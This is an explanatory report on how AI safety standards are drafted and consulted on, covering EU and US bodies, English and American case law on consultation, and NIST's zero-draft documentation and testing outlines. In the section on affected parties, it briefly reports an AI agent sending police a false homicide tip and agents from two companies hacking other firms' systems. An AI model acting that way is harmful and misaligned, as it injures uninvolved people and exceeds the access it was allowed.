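# Early consultation on AI safety standards with developers, researchers and affected people

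## What AI safety standards are, who drafts them and who is consulted

AI safety standards are written specifications of how organisations should design, test, document and monitor AI systems to reduce the harm they do. A standard may cover management inside a company, such as who has to approve a release, or measurement, such as how to test whether a model can help someone break into a computer network. Committees of experts write most of these standards, but much of what they need to know has to come from outside the committee, from the companies that build AI systems, the researchers who study them and the people affected by them.

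Standards bodies and regulators usually ask outsiders for comment once they have a complete draft. An exploratory consultation comes earlier, when the body has no preliminary view and no respondent has to defend a position. The importance of this timing depends partly on the kind of text, because some "voluntary" texts end up working much like law.

### Standards, guidance, codes of practice and binding rules

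ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, define a technical standard as a document that experts agree by consensus, that a recognised body approves, and that contains rules or guidelines for repeated use. Consensus means that no important group with an interest in the standard keeps opposing it on a point of substance, so it doesn't require unanimity. An AI example is EN 18286:2026, a European standard for quality management, which covers a company's internal procedures for controlling design, testing, record-keeping and the correction of faults. It applies to providers of "high-risk" AI, the category in EU law for systems that act as safety components of regulated products or that can seriously affect people in listed areas such as hiring, credit and policing.

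Official guidance explains how a public authority interprets a law or what it considers good practice. In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on which AI systems count as high-risk. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* explains that, under the draft, software that tunes the combustion of a household gas appliance is high-risk even if its maker describes it as an efficiency feature, because a failure could release carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. Such guidance doesn't bind the courts, but companies follow it because the authority that wrote it often has a say in enforcement.

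A code of practice sets out how to comply with a law, and companies choose whether to sign it. Companies that sign the EU's code for general-purpose AI, for example, must assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking severe risks, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

Companies must follow a binding rule. The main example in AI is the EU's AI Act, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes its current state. Companies that engage in prohibited practices, such as social scoring, risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Makers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

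A voluntary standard can have legal effect, and EN 18286 is the clearest case. The European standards organisations wrote it in response to the Commission's request for AI standards. In October 2026 the Commission published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, the first time it had done so for a standard under the AI Act. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a provider that implements the standard gains a "presumption of conformity" with Article 17 of the Act, which covers quality management. Authorities then assume that the provider complies unless they can show otherwise. A provider may meet Article 17 in some other way, but it must then prove that its way is good enough. Lawyers call a standard with this status "harmonised", and in 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a dispute about building materials, that harmonised standards form part of EU law.

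Some texts have a weaker legal effect. Laboratories (the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models) that sign the EU code may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard replaces it, while those that don't sign have to justify their alternative. A Texas AI statute that took effect in January 2026 gives a defence to a company that finds its own violation through internal review, if it substantially follows a risk framework from the US standards agency NIST. A text can also gain influence without legal backing. Mondaq's *The EU’s New AI Transparency Rules* predicts that the EU's separate, voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content will become a benchmark for regulators and customers. Anyone who skips a consultation because the text is voluntary may therefore be underestimating its influence.

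### The drafting bodies in December 2026

International AI standards come mostly from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a subcommittee that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run together. Its members are national standards bodies, such as ANSI in the United States and BSI in Britain. Each member appoints experts, and each full member has one vote. The subcommittee's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. Auditors can certify companies against it.

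CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards organisations, formed a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. It adopts international texts where they fit and writes its own, such as EN 18286, where EU law requires more. National bodies hold the votes here as well. The consumer organisation ANEC and the European Trade Union Confederation can take part and comment but not vote. The openness of this work is in dispute. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, which handles complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to improve it (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

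The EU AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models and organised the drafting of the code of practice for them, but it doesn't write technical standards.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce, publishes voluntary guidance, most importantly its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. NIST cannot regulate AI companies. It also prepares preliminary texts, called "zero drafts", for the private-sector bodies that write the actual standards. NIST has a consortium for outside input. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* reported that by May 2026 it had grown to more than 280 organisations, including local governments, nonprofits and large technology companies. It is hard to establish what the members have told NIST. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium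 reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that the agency had published no records of the consortium's meetings.

The American centre for testing AI models began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Department of Commerce turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Since the autumn of 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its tasks include making voluntary testing agreements with developers and working with NIST staff to help industry develop voluntary standards, so it supports the drafting of standards but doesn't issue binding ones. The centre is small, with a budget of $10 million a year according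 to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from November 2026, which also reported that it had no permanent director and that its staff were informally reporting to the White House.

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act to back these bodies. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of Congress were still reworking the main federal bill on frontier AI at the start of December 2026. A NIST text therefore has to gain acceptance on its merits, through contracts or through state law, whereas a JTC 21 text can lead directly to a legal presumption.

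### The usual drafting stages

An international standard passes through a fixed sequence, and the European one is close to it.

| Stage | What happens | Who can normally comment |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A member proposes a project with a title and scope, and the committee votes on starting it | National standards bodies |
| Working draft | A group of nominated experts writes the text | The experts in the group |
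| Committee draft | The wider committee reviews the text; some projects skip this stage | National bodies and partner organisations |
| **Enquiry** | All national members comment and vote on a complete draft, usually over twelve weeks | **The public, for the first time, through its national body** |
| Final approval | Members vote yes or no on the finished text; some projects skip this vote | National bodies |
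| Publication | The standards body issues the text and later reviews it | Anyone, for the next revision |

Some standards bodies, including BSI, post new proposals for public comment. But members of the public usually first hear about a standard at the enquiry, after the committee has settled the scope, the structure and most of the wording. The comment form has columns for the clause and the proposed change, which makes it easy to ask for "should" to become "shall" in clause 6 but hard to argue that the committee chose the wrong problem.

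The public can wait a long time for its first chance to comment on a draft standard, which comes at the public enquiry. The Commission first requested AI standards from CEN and CENELEC in May 2023. The draft of EN 18286 went to public enquiry at the end of October 2025, almost two and a half years later, and the Commission published the reference the following October. By then the two organisations had also decided to let late AI drafts go from a successful enquiry to publication without the separate final vote. This saves months but leaves the public little chance to comment after the enquiry.

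Regulators have more freedom over timing. An American agency making a binding rule must normally publish a proposal and take comments on it. Before proposing anything, it may also issue a request for information, which is an open list of questions. The European Commission gave the public five weeks, from 19 May to 23 June 2026, to respond to its draft guidelines on high-risk systems. Mondaq's *EU Commission Opens Public Discusson On Draft Guidelines* lists developers, businesses, public authorities, academics, civil society organisations and members of the public among those invited. The Commission had also asked for views and practical examples in the summer of 2025, before the draft existed, so regulators can consult early even under heavy time pressure.

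### Developers, researchers and affected parties

Developers know things that nobody else can observe directly, such as how they trained a model, what their internal tests showed, which incidents never reached the press and what a given safeguard costs to run. They include the laboratories, smaller companies and those that release "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. A laboratory with a large compliance department can meet a demanding standard and may even gain from one that its smaller rivals struggle to meet, while a company of twenty people mostly wants requirements it can afford. All of them have reason to be careful in public, because a frank answer about a failed safeguard may reach competitors, customers, a plaintiff's lawyer or the authority that will later enforce the rule.

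Researchers bring methods, and often an outsider's view of where the developers' methods fall short. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has studied the testing of AI agents (systems that carry out many steps with little human prompting), told AP that if an agent books a flight, the older tests check only whether the booking is correct, so they miss a serious mistake that the agent made on the way. A standards committee needs this sort of knowledge before it decides what a test should measure. Researchers generally want access to models and freedom to publish, and what they risk depends on who pays them. An academic or independent researcher may lose access to a company's systems, while one funded by a laboratory may lose the next grant. Laboratory employees know the most but are the least free to talk, because they are bound by confidentiality agreements and their employer can dismiss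 them. AP mentions an Anthropic engineer who warned about the dangers of AI development after resigning. One case doesn't show how many others keep quiet, but a consulting body that hears from laboratory staff only through official company submissions should expect to miss some of what they think.

Affected parties bear the effects of AI systems without building them. Some are easy to identify from the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, such as job applicants, borrowers, people buying health or life insurance, students and migrants. Others don't know they are affected until something happens. AP reports that an AI agent sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, and anyone named in such a tip would have had no dealings with the developer. Companies can be affected too. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* notes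 that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their agents hacked into other firms' systems. Affected people and organisations know what a failure looks like to those it harms, how long it takes to notice and whether complaining helps. They tend to want prevention, notice and some way to put things right. Speaking up can mean losing privacy, giving unpaid time or, for a worker who criticises an employer's software, losing a job.

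Existing channels suit affected people worst. To join NIST's consortium, an organisation must be able to contribute expertise, products, data or models. That is sensible for a measurement project, but a tenants' association is unlikely to qualify. The new Super Intelligence Force, a White House body that President Trump announced in October 2026, is responsible for coordinating the government's engagement with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies. This covers a broader range of people, but coordinating engagement is not the same as asking them what a standard should contain.

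### Why AI safety is hard to consult on

AI companies hold much of the evidence for the standards that would govern them. This is true to a degree of any industry, but American car regulators can gather their own evidence, and they do so by buying cars, crashing them and publishing the results. Outside evaluators of AI depend on the developer for much of their access, and AP notes that the large companies can limit that access or skip the evaluations altogether. A committee deciding what a safety test should cover may therefore have to rely on accounts from the companies that will have to pass it.

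The technology also changes while the committee writes. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models; the Council and the Parliament added one during negotiations, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Since then developers have moved from chatbots towards agents, for which, according to Kapoor, no standard process of safety testing yet exists. An answer that a developer gives in good faith when drafting starts may describe a product that the company no longer sells when it ends. Faster drafting alone won't fix this, but delay causes other problems too. EU legislators postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 partly because the harmonised standards were late.

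Experts disagree about how large the risks are and which ones matter. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared computing's Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, have warned that people could lose control of advanced AI; LeCun has dismissed the fear. CAISI concentrates on what it calls "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told AP that treating safety as a matter of national security overshadows the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. More data might narrow the dispute over losing control of AI, but the dispute over which risks matter is partly about whose harms a standard should count. A committee that sets its scope before consulting outsiders has, in effect, already decided that question.

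## What makes a consultation exploratory

A consultation by a standards body or regulator is exploratory if it meets three conditions. First, the body has no preliminary view on what the standard should say. Second, the answers can still change which problem the standard addresses. Third, the consultation doesn't commit the body to following the answers or the people who answer to supporting the result.

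Suppose a committee asks what has gone wrong when AI agents acted without supervision, and how anyone found out. After reading the answers, it might write a standard on permissions or record-keeping, or decide not to write one. If it instead asks how many months a company should keep an agent's activity logs, it has already decided that poor record-keeping is the problem. The committee could ask either question two years before any draft, so an early date doesn't by itself make a consultation exploratory.

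The body has a preliminary view once it has drafted clauses or told a minister which way it is leaning. Individual members' hunches don't count, since experts always have opinions and a good committee needs people who have them. The boundary is blurry in practice. If every member privately favours the same test, the body effectively has a view, and an outsider would struggle to detect it.

A consultation also isn't exploratory if the body running it has already chosen the problem, even if it is quite unsure of the answer. Suppose the body asks how to measure whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon, and has no preferred method. Researchers can answer freely, but someone who thinks consumer fraud is more urgent has nowhere to say so. The exercise may still be very useful as a technical inquiry.

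Freedom from commitment affects what people are willing to say. A laboratory that expects the standards body to treat its answer as a promise will probably have its lawyers write the answer. The body needs the same freedom, because it can't test an awkward idea in public if everyone treats the question as an announcement of a decision.

### Drafts, negotiations, committees and lobbying

Draft-stage consultation, such as the public enquiry on an international standard, starts from a text that already states what the standard would require.

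In a negotiation, the participants try to agree on the text itself. Under the Negotiated Rulemaking Act, American agencies sometimes convene representatives of the affected interests to work out a proposed rule. The expert groups that write ISO standards do something similar, because they need consensus. Candour can weaken a participant's position in this setting. A developer that admits a test is cheap to run loses its best argument for an exemption. In an exploratory consultation, the developer can admit this more easily because there is no requirement yet.

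In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act imposes conditions, including balanced membership, on advisory committees, which are groups chosen to give collective advice. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that studies how other agencies work, explains the Act's limits in a note to its Recommendation 2018-7, *Public Engagement in Rulemaking* (2018). According to the note, an agency can hold meetings without triggering the Act as long as the group isn't collaborating to offer it a set of proposals. Twenty researchers could each describe how their tests failed without triggering the Act, but they might trigger it if they drew up five joint recommendations. The legal distinction happens to suit an exploratory consultation, which has more use for twenty differing accounts than for one agreed position.

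Lobbying is harder to separate from consultation. A lobbyist usually makes the first approach and wants a particular outcome, but officials also invite lobbyists in. In an English case from 2013, ministers had discussed a cut in lawyers' recoverable costs with insurers but not with the solicitors who would lose money, and the solicitors sued. Lord Justice Elias rejected their claim and saw no principled way to decide when discussions amount to consultation. He asked whether information that an interest group volunteers, if it isn't consultation, becomes consultation when the government requests it. The Court of Appeal approved his reasoning in *The National Council for Civil Liberties, R (on the application of)*, a 2025 judgment about police powers over protests.

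The judges were deciding when legal duties arise, and they had good reason not to regulate every ministerial meeting. A more practical test for someone designing a consultation is whether the body chooses the questions, puts them to people with opposing interests and records the answers. Much early contact fails this test. Michael Sant'Ambrogio and Glen Staszewski, who wrote the research report behind Recommendation 2018-7, say in The Regulatory Review's *Public Engagement in Rulemaking* that American agencies mostly start engaging with the public long before they publish a proposal, but tend to do it in an unstructured way.

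### How much the asking body has already decided

Public bodies can consult in several ways before a full draft exists. These differ mainly in how much the body has already decided.

| Instrument | What the body has normally decided | What the answers can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (US) | That a subject deserves attention | Whether to act, on which problem, and how |
| Green paper (EU and UK) | The topic, and often a range of ideas | The direction of policy and whether to legislate |
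| Call for evidence (EU) | That it is planning an initiative, with a first account of the problem and often some options | The account of the problem and the choice of options |
| Advance notice of proposed rulemaking (US) | One or more tentative options | Which option to propose |
| Discussion paper (accounting) | Preliminary views on the main questions | Those views, before anyone drafts the standard |
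| Proposed rule or draft standard | A complete text | Mostly details, sometimes more |

In Recommendation 2018-7, the source of the American distinctions, ACUS says that agencies generally use a request for information when they are deciding whether to proceed at all and, if so, what general approach to take. They generally use an advance notice once they have one or more tentative options and want help choosing between them. A request for information can therefore meet all three conditions, while an advance notice usually does not meet the first.

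The word "generally" matters because ACUS lists four uses for both instruments together in the same recommendation, from finding out how large a problem is to refining a proposed rule. Some agencies also use other names, such as "notice of inquiry". Anyone who wants to know what an agency has decided therefore has to read the questions as well as the title.

ACUS also advises agencies to pose detailed questions, make clear that they are receptive, and say that they welcome comments on matters they didn't ask about. If an agency then proposes a rule, it should explain how the comments influenced the rule. This suits a non-binding consultation because the agency can still reject an answer but has to account for how it handled it.

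Recommendation 2021-3, in ACUS's *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021), deals with the choices an agency considers before it publishes a proposal. It defines a "regulatory alternative" broadly enough to include a different method of regulating, a different level of strictness, or not regulating at all. This is close to the condition that answers can change the problem, but an agency might consider every possible way of regulating one risk without asking whether it has picked the right risk. ACUS suggests that the proposal should discuss the reasonable alternatives the agency rejected and its reasons, even for alternatives it believes the law rules out. Neither recommendation binds any agency, but both carry some weight because the assembly that adopts them includes members from 50 federal agencies and 40 outside experts, according to Fois (2024), then chair of ACUS.

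The European instruments are looser. In a call for evidence, the European Commission describes a planned initiative and invites feedback, usually for about four weeks. The description can range from little more than a statement of the problem to a set of policy options with their likely effects. A green paper opens a debate on a topic and doesn't commit its author to legislate, although British governments have used the name for documents with fairly firm proposals. A white paper normally goes further. The consultation on the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI was early, since it opened more than a year before the Commission proposed the AI Act, but it wasn't exploratory, because the paper already favoured mandatory requirements for high-risk uses.

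Accounting standard-setters are unusually explicit about how provisional their early views are. The International Accounting Standards Board, which writes the financial reporting rules that companies use in most of the world outside the United States, often publishes a discussion paper before it drafts a standard. The paper normally states the board's "preliminary views", which is a formal term. In a 2020 paper on goodwill (the amount a company pays for another business above the value of that business's identifiable net assets), the board's preliminary view was that companies should not go back to writing goodwill down by a set amount each year. The board disclosed that only eight of its fourteen members agreed, so respondents could see how easily it might change its mind.

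The American board that sets accounting standards for state and local governments can issue an "Invitation to Comment" before its members have formed views, and a document called "Preliminary Views" once they have. AI standards bodies have no equivalent labels in general use, so respondents often have to guess whether a body has already formed its views.

### The Gunning principles

English courts have spent forty years working out what makes a consultation fair. In 1985 they dealt with the London borough of Brent, which wanted to close four schools and merge them with others. Most parents received a short paper on 4 or 5 June, with very little in it about costs, and had to reply by 15 June. The judge called the process "woefully deficient". The parents' barrister, Stephen Sedley, had argued for four requirements, and lawyers now call them the Gunning principles, after the case:

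1. The authority must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
2. It must give enough reasons for them to allow people to consider them intelligently and respond.
3. It must allow adequate time.
4. It must take the answers conscientiously into account when it decides.

The UK Supreme Court endorsed the four principles in 2014. They apply to public authorities, so they are more directly relevant to a regulator than to a private standards committee, but people who design consultations often use them as a checklist.

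The first two principles conflict in an exploratory consultation. A body that consults very early has no proposal to explain, but if it waits until it can give full reasons, it is probably no longer open on the main question.

The Court of Appeal considered this question in *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Eveleigh and others* (2023). The British government had surveyed disabled people and their carers before publishing a National Disability Strategy in July 2021. The survey was 67 pages long and mostly multiple choice, with four boxes for free text. A High Court judge ruled that the survey was a consultation and that the government had broken the second principle by not telling respondents what it was considering for the strategy. He declared the strategy unlawful.

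The appeal judges overturned his ruling. They held that the Gunning principles assume a specific decision that is likely to affect particular people directly, and a proposal that is open enough for the answers to influence it but "crystallised" enough for the authority to explain it. The survey came before the government had such a proposal. Nobody had suggested that officials had a secret draft, so the missing information didn't exist and the government couldn't have given it to respondents.

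The ruling resolves the tension by exempting exploratory consultation from the rules. A public authority may ask open questions without having a proposal to explain. This is sensible, because the opposite ruling would have given every authority a reason to draft a proposal before consulting. But the High Court judge fairly objected that it was circular to argue that the authority had no duty to inform people because it had so obviously failed to inform them. The ruling leaves authorities with some incentive to keep their plans vague, or to describe them as vaguer than they are. It also means that an exploratory round can't replace a consultation on the eventual proposal where the law requires one.

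The information people need to answer well depends on the question. To judge a proposal, they need to see it and the reasons for it. To say what has gone wrong and for whom, they need to know what the consulting body has learned so far, what it hasn't decided, what it has no power to change and what it will do with their replies. The body can tell them all of this without having a preliminary view, so it can follow the spirit of the second principle even when the law doesn't require it to.

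### The American closed-mind test

American law on this problem focuses on the decision-maker. In the late 1970s, the Federal Trade Commission was considering rules on advertising to children, and advertisers sued to keep its chairman, Michael Pertschuk, out of the process. A trial court found that he had prejudged the issues and disqualified him. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many cases about agencies, reversed that decision in 1979. It held that an official must step aside from making a rule only on a "clear and convincing showing" of "an unalterably closed mind" on matters critical to the outcome.

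That test is very hard for a challenger to meet. An official may favour one answer, say so in speeches and still take part, as long as some argument might in principle change the official's mind. The U.S. Supreme Court was no stricter in 2020, in a dispute about exemptions from the requirement that employers' health plans cover contraception. The agencies had issued interim rules, taken comments and then adopted final rules with only minor changes. The Regulatory Review's *Health Care Coverage, Contraception, and the Court* (2020) recounts that a lower court had found the two sets "virtually identical" and concluded that the agencies hadn't kept an open mind. The Supreme Court said that the main statute on agency procedure contains no test of open-mindedness.

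There is a reasonable case for this leniency, since governments appoint officials partly for their views, and a court that tried to measure open-mindedness would be guessing at what officials think. It also means an American agency may lawfully take comments on a text it fully expects to keep. ACUS asks for more, advising agencies to show "a sincere desire to learn", but respondents can't enforce this advice.

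The Gunning principles start to apply too late to protect an exploratory consultation, and a body with a firm preliminary view can easily pass the closed-mind test. A standards body that wants people to believe its questions are open will therefore have to show it in other ways, such as by publishing what it has and hasn't decided.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a regulator publishes a paper on testing AI models before release. It lists three options: testing by the developer, by an outside evaluator, or by a government laboratory. The paper estimates the cost of only the first, perhaps just because developers already test their own models and could supply figures. But respondents can't compare the options, and most will conclude that the regulator has already chosen developer testing.

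The Supreme Court's 2014 case concerned a similar problem. The London borough of Haringey had consulted residents on a scheme that cut support for local tax bills, without explaining that it could have absorbed its loss of funding in other ways, as 58% of English authorities had. The court held that fairness required at least a brief mention of the alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them. Purchase notes on the UKSC Blog that an authority may still consult on a preferred option but will often have to say considerably more about the ones it rejected. By that standard, the testing paper might pass as a consultation on a preferred option if the regulator says it has one. To make the consultation exploratory, the regulator should either estimate all three costs, even roughly, or remove the single figure and ask respondents for evidence on each option.

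If a law orders a body to issue a standard on incident reporting within twelve months, the body can't honestly ask whether there should be one. It may still be able to ask which incidents matter, who should hear about them and what has prevented reporting so far. In Recommendation 2021-3, ACUS tells agencies to consider how much discretion the statute leaves them, what deadlines they face and what harm delay might do. How much is really open then depends on the schedule. If drafting takes three months, comments and revision five, and publication two, the body has two months to ask its questions and read the answers, which is tight but workable. If the open questions go out in month four, when drafting should already have begun, the answers are unlikely to change the scope. The body should say in the first paragraph of the consultation document which matters the statute has already decided,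 so that people don't spend time arguing against them.

The third case is a text that some laboratories have already seen. English law is surprisingly permissive here. In the protest case, the Home Office sent draft clauses and eight questions to police bodies in December 2022 and received their comments six days later. It did not show the clauses to anyone representing protesters. The Court of Appeal held that this was "engagement" and not formal consultation, so the one-sidedness wasn't unlawful. It stressed that the police are arms of the state, which made the exchange essentially internal to government. That part of the reasoning wouldn't cover AI laboratories, which are private companies that would have to follow the standard. The earlier case about the insurers might cover them, because the insurers were also a private interest.

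Once the body running a consultation has written a draft, it has a preliminary view and the consultation is no longer exploratory, whatever a court would say. If it has shown the draft to some laboratories and then publishes a list of open questions, those laboratories can tailor their answers to wording that other respondents haven't seen. It would do better to publish the draft, say who saw it and when, and run an ordinary draft-stage consultation. If a laboratory instead wrote the text and sent it in unasked, the body hasn't adopted anything and can still ask open questions, as long as it discloses the proposal to everyone.

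The last case is the opposite extreme, a paper too open for anyone to answer. "What are your views on AI safety?" meets all three conditions but will produce very little that a committee can use. During argument in the disability case, a judge imagined a single web page asking people for up to three ideas that would improve their lives. The claimants' barrister conceded that this would be information gathering and would not be unfair. Such a page might work, because the request is concrete and disabled people know their own lives well. Very few people know as much about "AI safety" in general. Several claimants said they couldn't see how the actual survey's questions would inform the strategy, which suggests that people need to know a question's purpose as well as its subject.

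The remedy is to make the questions specific about experience and leave them open about solutions. Here is a question on model testing that sounds neutral and isn't:

> How long before release should developers give independent evaluators access to a new model, so that they can test it for dangerous capabilities?

It looks open because any number of weeks will do. But whoever wrote it has already decided that the important testing happens before release, that outsiders should do it, that it should look for dangerous capabilities, and that the amount of time is what remains to be settled. A company whose worst failure began when a customer connected a harmless-looking model to a payment system has no way to report that. A neutral version might read:

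> Describe a serious safety problem or near miss in an AI model or product that you know about first-hand. When and how did someone discover it? What part, if any, did testing play, and what might have revealed the problem sooner?

An evaluator can still say that they needed three more weeks with a model, and a nurse can still report a fault that no test had covered. The replies will be longer and harder to compare than numbers, so the body has to set aside time to read them. It should also add a sentence saying that it hasn't yet decided whether the standard will cover testing at all.

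## Two recent drafting processes, by NIST and the EU

NIST and the EU AI Office each asked the public open questions before drafting a text on AI. NIST started in March 2025 with a list of possible subjects for standards, and by December 2026 it had published one complete draft, on how to document AI models and datasets. The AI Office started in July 2024 with questions about a code of practice for general-purpose models, and it finished the code within a year. Much of the difference in speed is probably because the AI Act gave the Office a deadline, whereas no law obliges anyone to adopt a NIST zero draft.

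### NIST's zero drafts

CADE's *NIST launches AI standards ‘Zero Drafts’ pilot project* (2025) traces the idea of zero drafts, NIST's preliminary texts for standards bodies, to a symposium NIST held in September 2024. NIST launched the pilot in March 2025 in response to complaints that AI standards take too long and that too narrow a range of people writes them. NIST admits on its project page that these two problems are hard to fix together. Hearing from more people usually means more rounds of comment, and each round takes weeks.

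At the launch NIST offered four topics:

- documentation of AI systems and data, so that people who use or build on them know what they are getting
- testing, evaluation, verification and validation, which NIST shortens to TEVV
- a shared map of the parts of AI systems and of who does what
- technical measures, such as watermarks, against the risks of AI-generated content

It asked which of these to take up first, how broadly to define each one and what content to build on. People could also propose other topics. As ANSI (2025) described the plan, NIST would publish a concept paper, write a draft that took account of the responses, revise it after further comment and submit the result to a standards body.

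NIST had therefore settled the procedure before it asked any questions. It had also decided that the result would be a voluntary standard, that private-sector committees would finish it, and that each topic needed "a science-backed body of work" behind it. But it hadn't decided what any of the four standards should require, and respondents weren't bound by their answers, so this first round was close to exploratory.

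NIST's process was weakest in how it chose which problems to address. Someone worried about AI agents that exceed their permissions would have had to propose a fifth topic and persuade NIST that enough research existed to standardise it. This condition makes sense, because a committee can't do much with a practice that hardly anyone has tried. But it tends to exclude the newest problems, where early evidence from developers and users might be most valuable.

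NIST chose documentation and testing as its topics, a choice that NIST (2025) attributed to "community feedback". The project page adds that the agency adjusted the topics to avoid overlap with existing standards projects. Neither explanation includes a count of who supported each topic.

#### The two outlines

NIST released the outline on testing first, on 29 July 2025, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Seeks Comments on Outline for AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025). NIST asked for comments by 12 September, which gave people 45 days.

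NIST's *Outline* (2025) shows that the agency had already decided to make the standard a general framework to help organisations choose their own tests, because it thought testing methods were changing too fast to standardise. It had also picked the committee that would receive the text (INCITS/AI, which represents the United States in SC 42), modelled the structure on two existing international standards, and worked out how the main terms relate. Evaluation means judging something against criteria, and testing is one way to do this, using a fixed and repeatable procedure. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it suits its intended use.

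NIST invited people to challenge all of this, including the general direction, but it had already formed a preliminary view. A researcher who wanted the standard to prescribe a method for testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks would have been arguing against a decision that NIST had already given reasons for.

NIST's definition of validation ties it to the requirements of the organisation that uses or owns the system. Under it, a bank could validate loan-screening software against its own needs and consider applicants' needs only if it had counted them among its own. An applicant who had answered an open question about bad lending software might not realise that the table of definitions was the place to raise this.

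The outline on documentation followed in September 2025, with comments due by 17 October. NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) uses ordinary type for content that the agency expected to develop into the standard, and italics or boxes for the agency's own thinking, an unusual format that other bodies could easily copy. Readers can tell at once whether a sentence is something companies might one day have to follow or an explanation for reviewers. For people with limited time, NIST also ranked its questions by importance, with the documentation templates first.

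In one of the boxes, NIST disclosed a choice that readers of an ordinary draft might have missed. The original topic had possibly included documentation of whole AI systems, meaning a model together with the software around it, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers. NIST acknowledged "substantial interest" in covering systems but proposed to leave them out because researchers had studied such documentation less and fewer organisations had tried it. ACUS advises agencies to discuss the alternatives they reject, and this is a decent example. NIST also asked for views on the narrower scope, although by then it was up to those who wanted a wider one to make the case for it.

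The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, responded to the invitation. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, the group argued that many of the most significant risks come from how components interact, and it pointed to several research frameworks for documenting systems. It asked NIST to at least say that future work would focus on system-level documentation.

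The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) was more satisfied. It praised the outline's treatment of trade-offs and credited NIST with bringing government and industry together to "co-develop these pre-standards". That description leaves out many of the people NIST says it wants to hear from.

#### Who could reach NIST, and how

*AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a set of slides by Dunietz, the head of NIST's group on AI standards, lists four sources of input: email, listening sessions, a working group that coordinates federal agencies' work on AI standards, and the NIST AI Consortium. Anyone can send an email, while the working group and the consortium are membership bodies.

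At a listening session, an outside organisation convenes a meeting where people give NIST their views aloud. This could suit a nurse or a shop owner who would never mark up a technical document, and it costs NIST very little. But the host decides whom to invite and has to find the time and money, so NIST hears from groups that somebody is willing to host. A trade association can easily arrange a session. People whom a hiring system has wrongly rejected probably don't know one another or have an association to arrange one for them.

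Written submissions become part of the public record, and NIST warns that it may have to disclose them. However, the project page has the outlines and the draft but no collection of comments, so an outsider who wants to know what people asked for has to find the submissions that commenters chose to post themselves.

#### The draft of July 2026

NIST published the full draft on documentation at the end of July 2026, more than nine months after comments on the outline closed. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) sets out one template for datasets and another for models. People had about seven weeks to comment, until 16 September.

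The templates are very flexible. Of the fifteen main fields across the two templates, two are mandatory, three recommended and ten optional. The mandatory fields only identify the dataset or model. The evaluation field, where a company would report test results and risk analyses, is optional in both templates. A company could therefore name its model, publish no test results and still correctly claim that its document conforms to the template. An annex contains a more detailed "default profile", but organisations can use a different one if the default doesn't suit them.

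There is a reasonable argument for not making many fields compulsory. The templates have to work for a university's collection of flower photographs as well as a laboratory's newest model, and a long list of compulsory fields might put off the small organisations that most need a template. But optional fields make the templates less useful to a purchaser who wants to compare the safety of two models.

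Amironesei and Dunietz kept systems out of scope. They explained that there was too little literature for a standard to build on, and that they had found no principled way to include some components, such as the classifiers that check a model's output, without including the entire system. They asked anyone who disagreed to suggest where the boundary should go. This is much better than just asking for comments on clause 1, because critics learn which problem they would have to solve.

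They also asked commenters to disclose any use of AI assistants and to include real-world insights beyond what an assistant could easily supply. Other consulting bodies will probably need to make similar requests, now that a fluent ten-page response may contain nothing its sender has seen or done.

Little has visibly happened since comments closed. On 25 November 2026, the NIST project page still invited comments by 16 September and showed neither a revised draft nor a submission to INCITS/AI. But NIST had last updated the page on 14 August, so this is only weak evidence that work has stalled. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026) reported that NIST might still use late comments in its contributions to later standards work.

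The testing draft is further behind. More than fourteen months after comments on the outline closed, the project page still had only the outline. In August 2026 NIST asked for comments on a different text, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which describes how an organisation can build its own assessment of an AI system. NIST asked, among other things, how to define testing, evaluation, validation and verification. Someone who had already sent NIST a definition of "validation" in 2025 might not have known whether to send it again.

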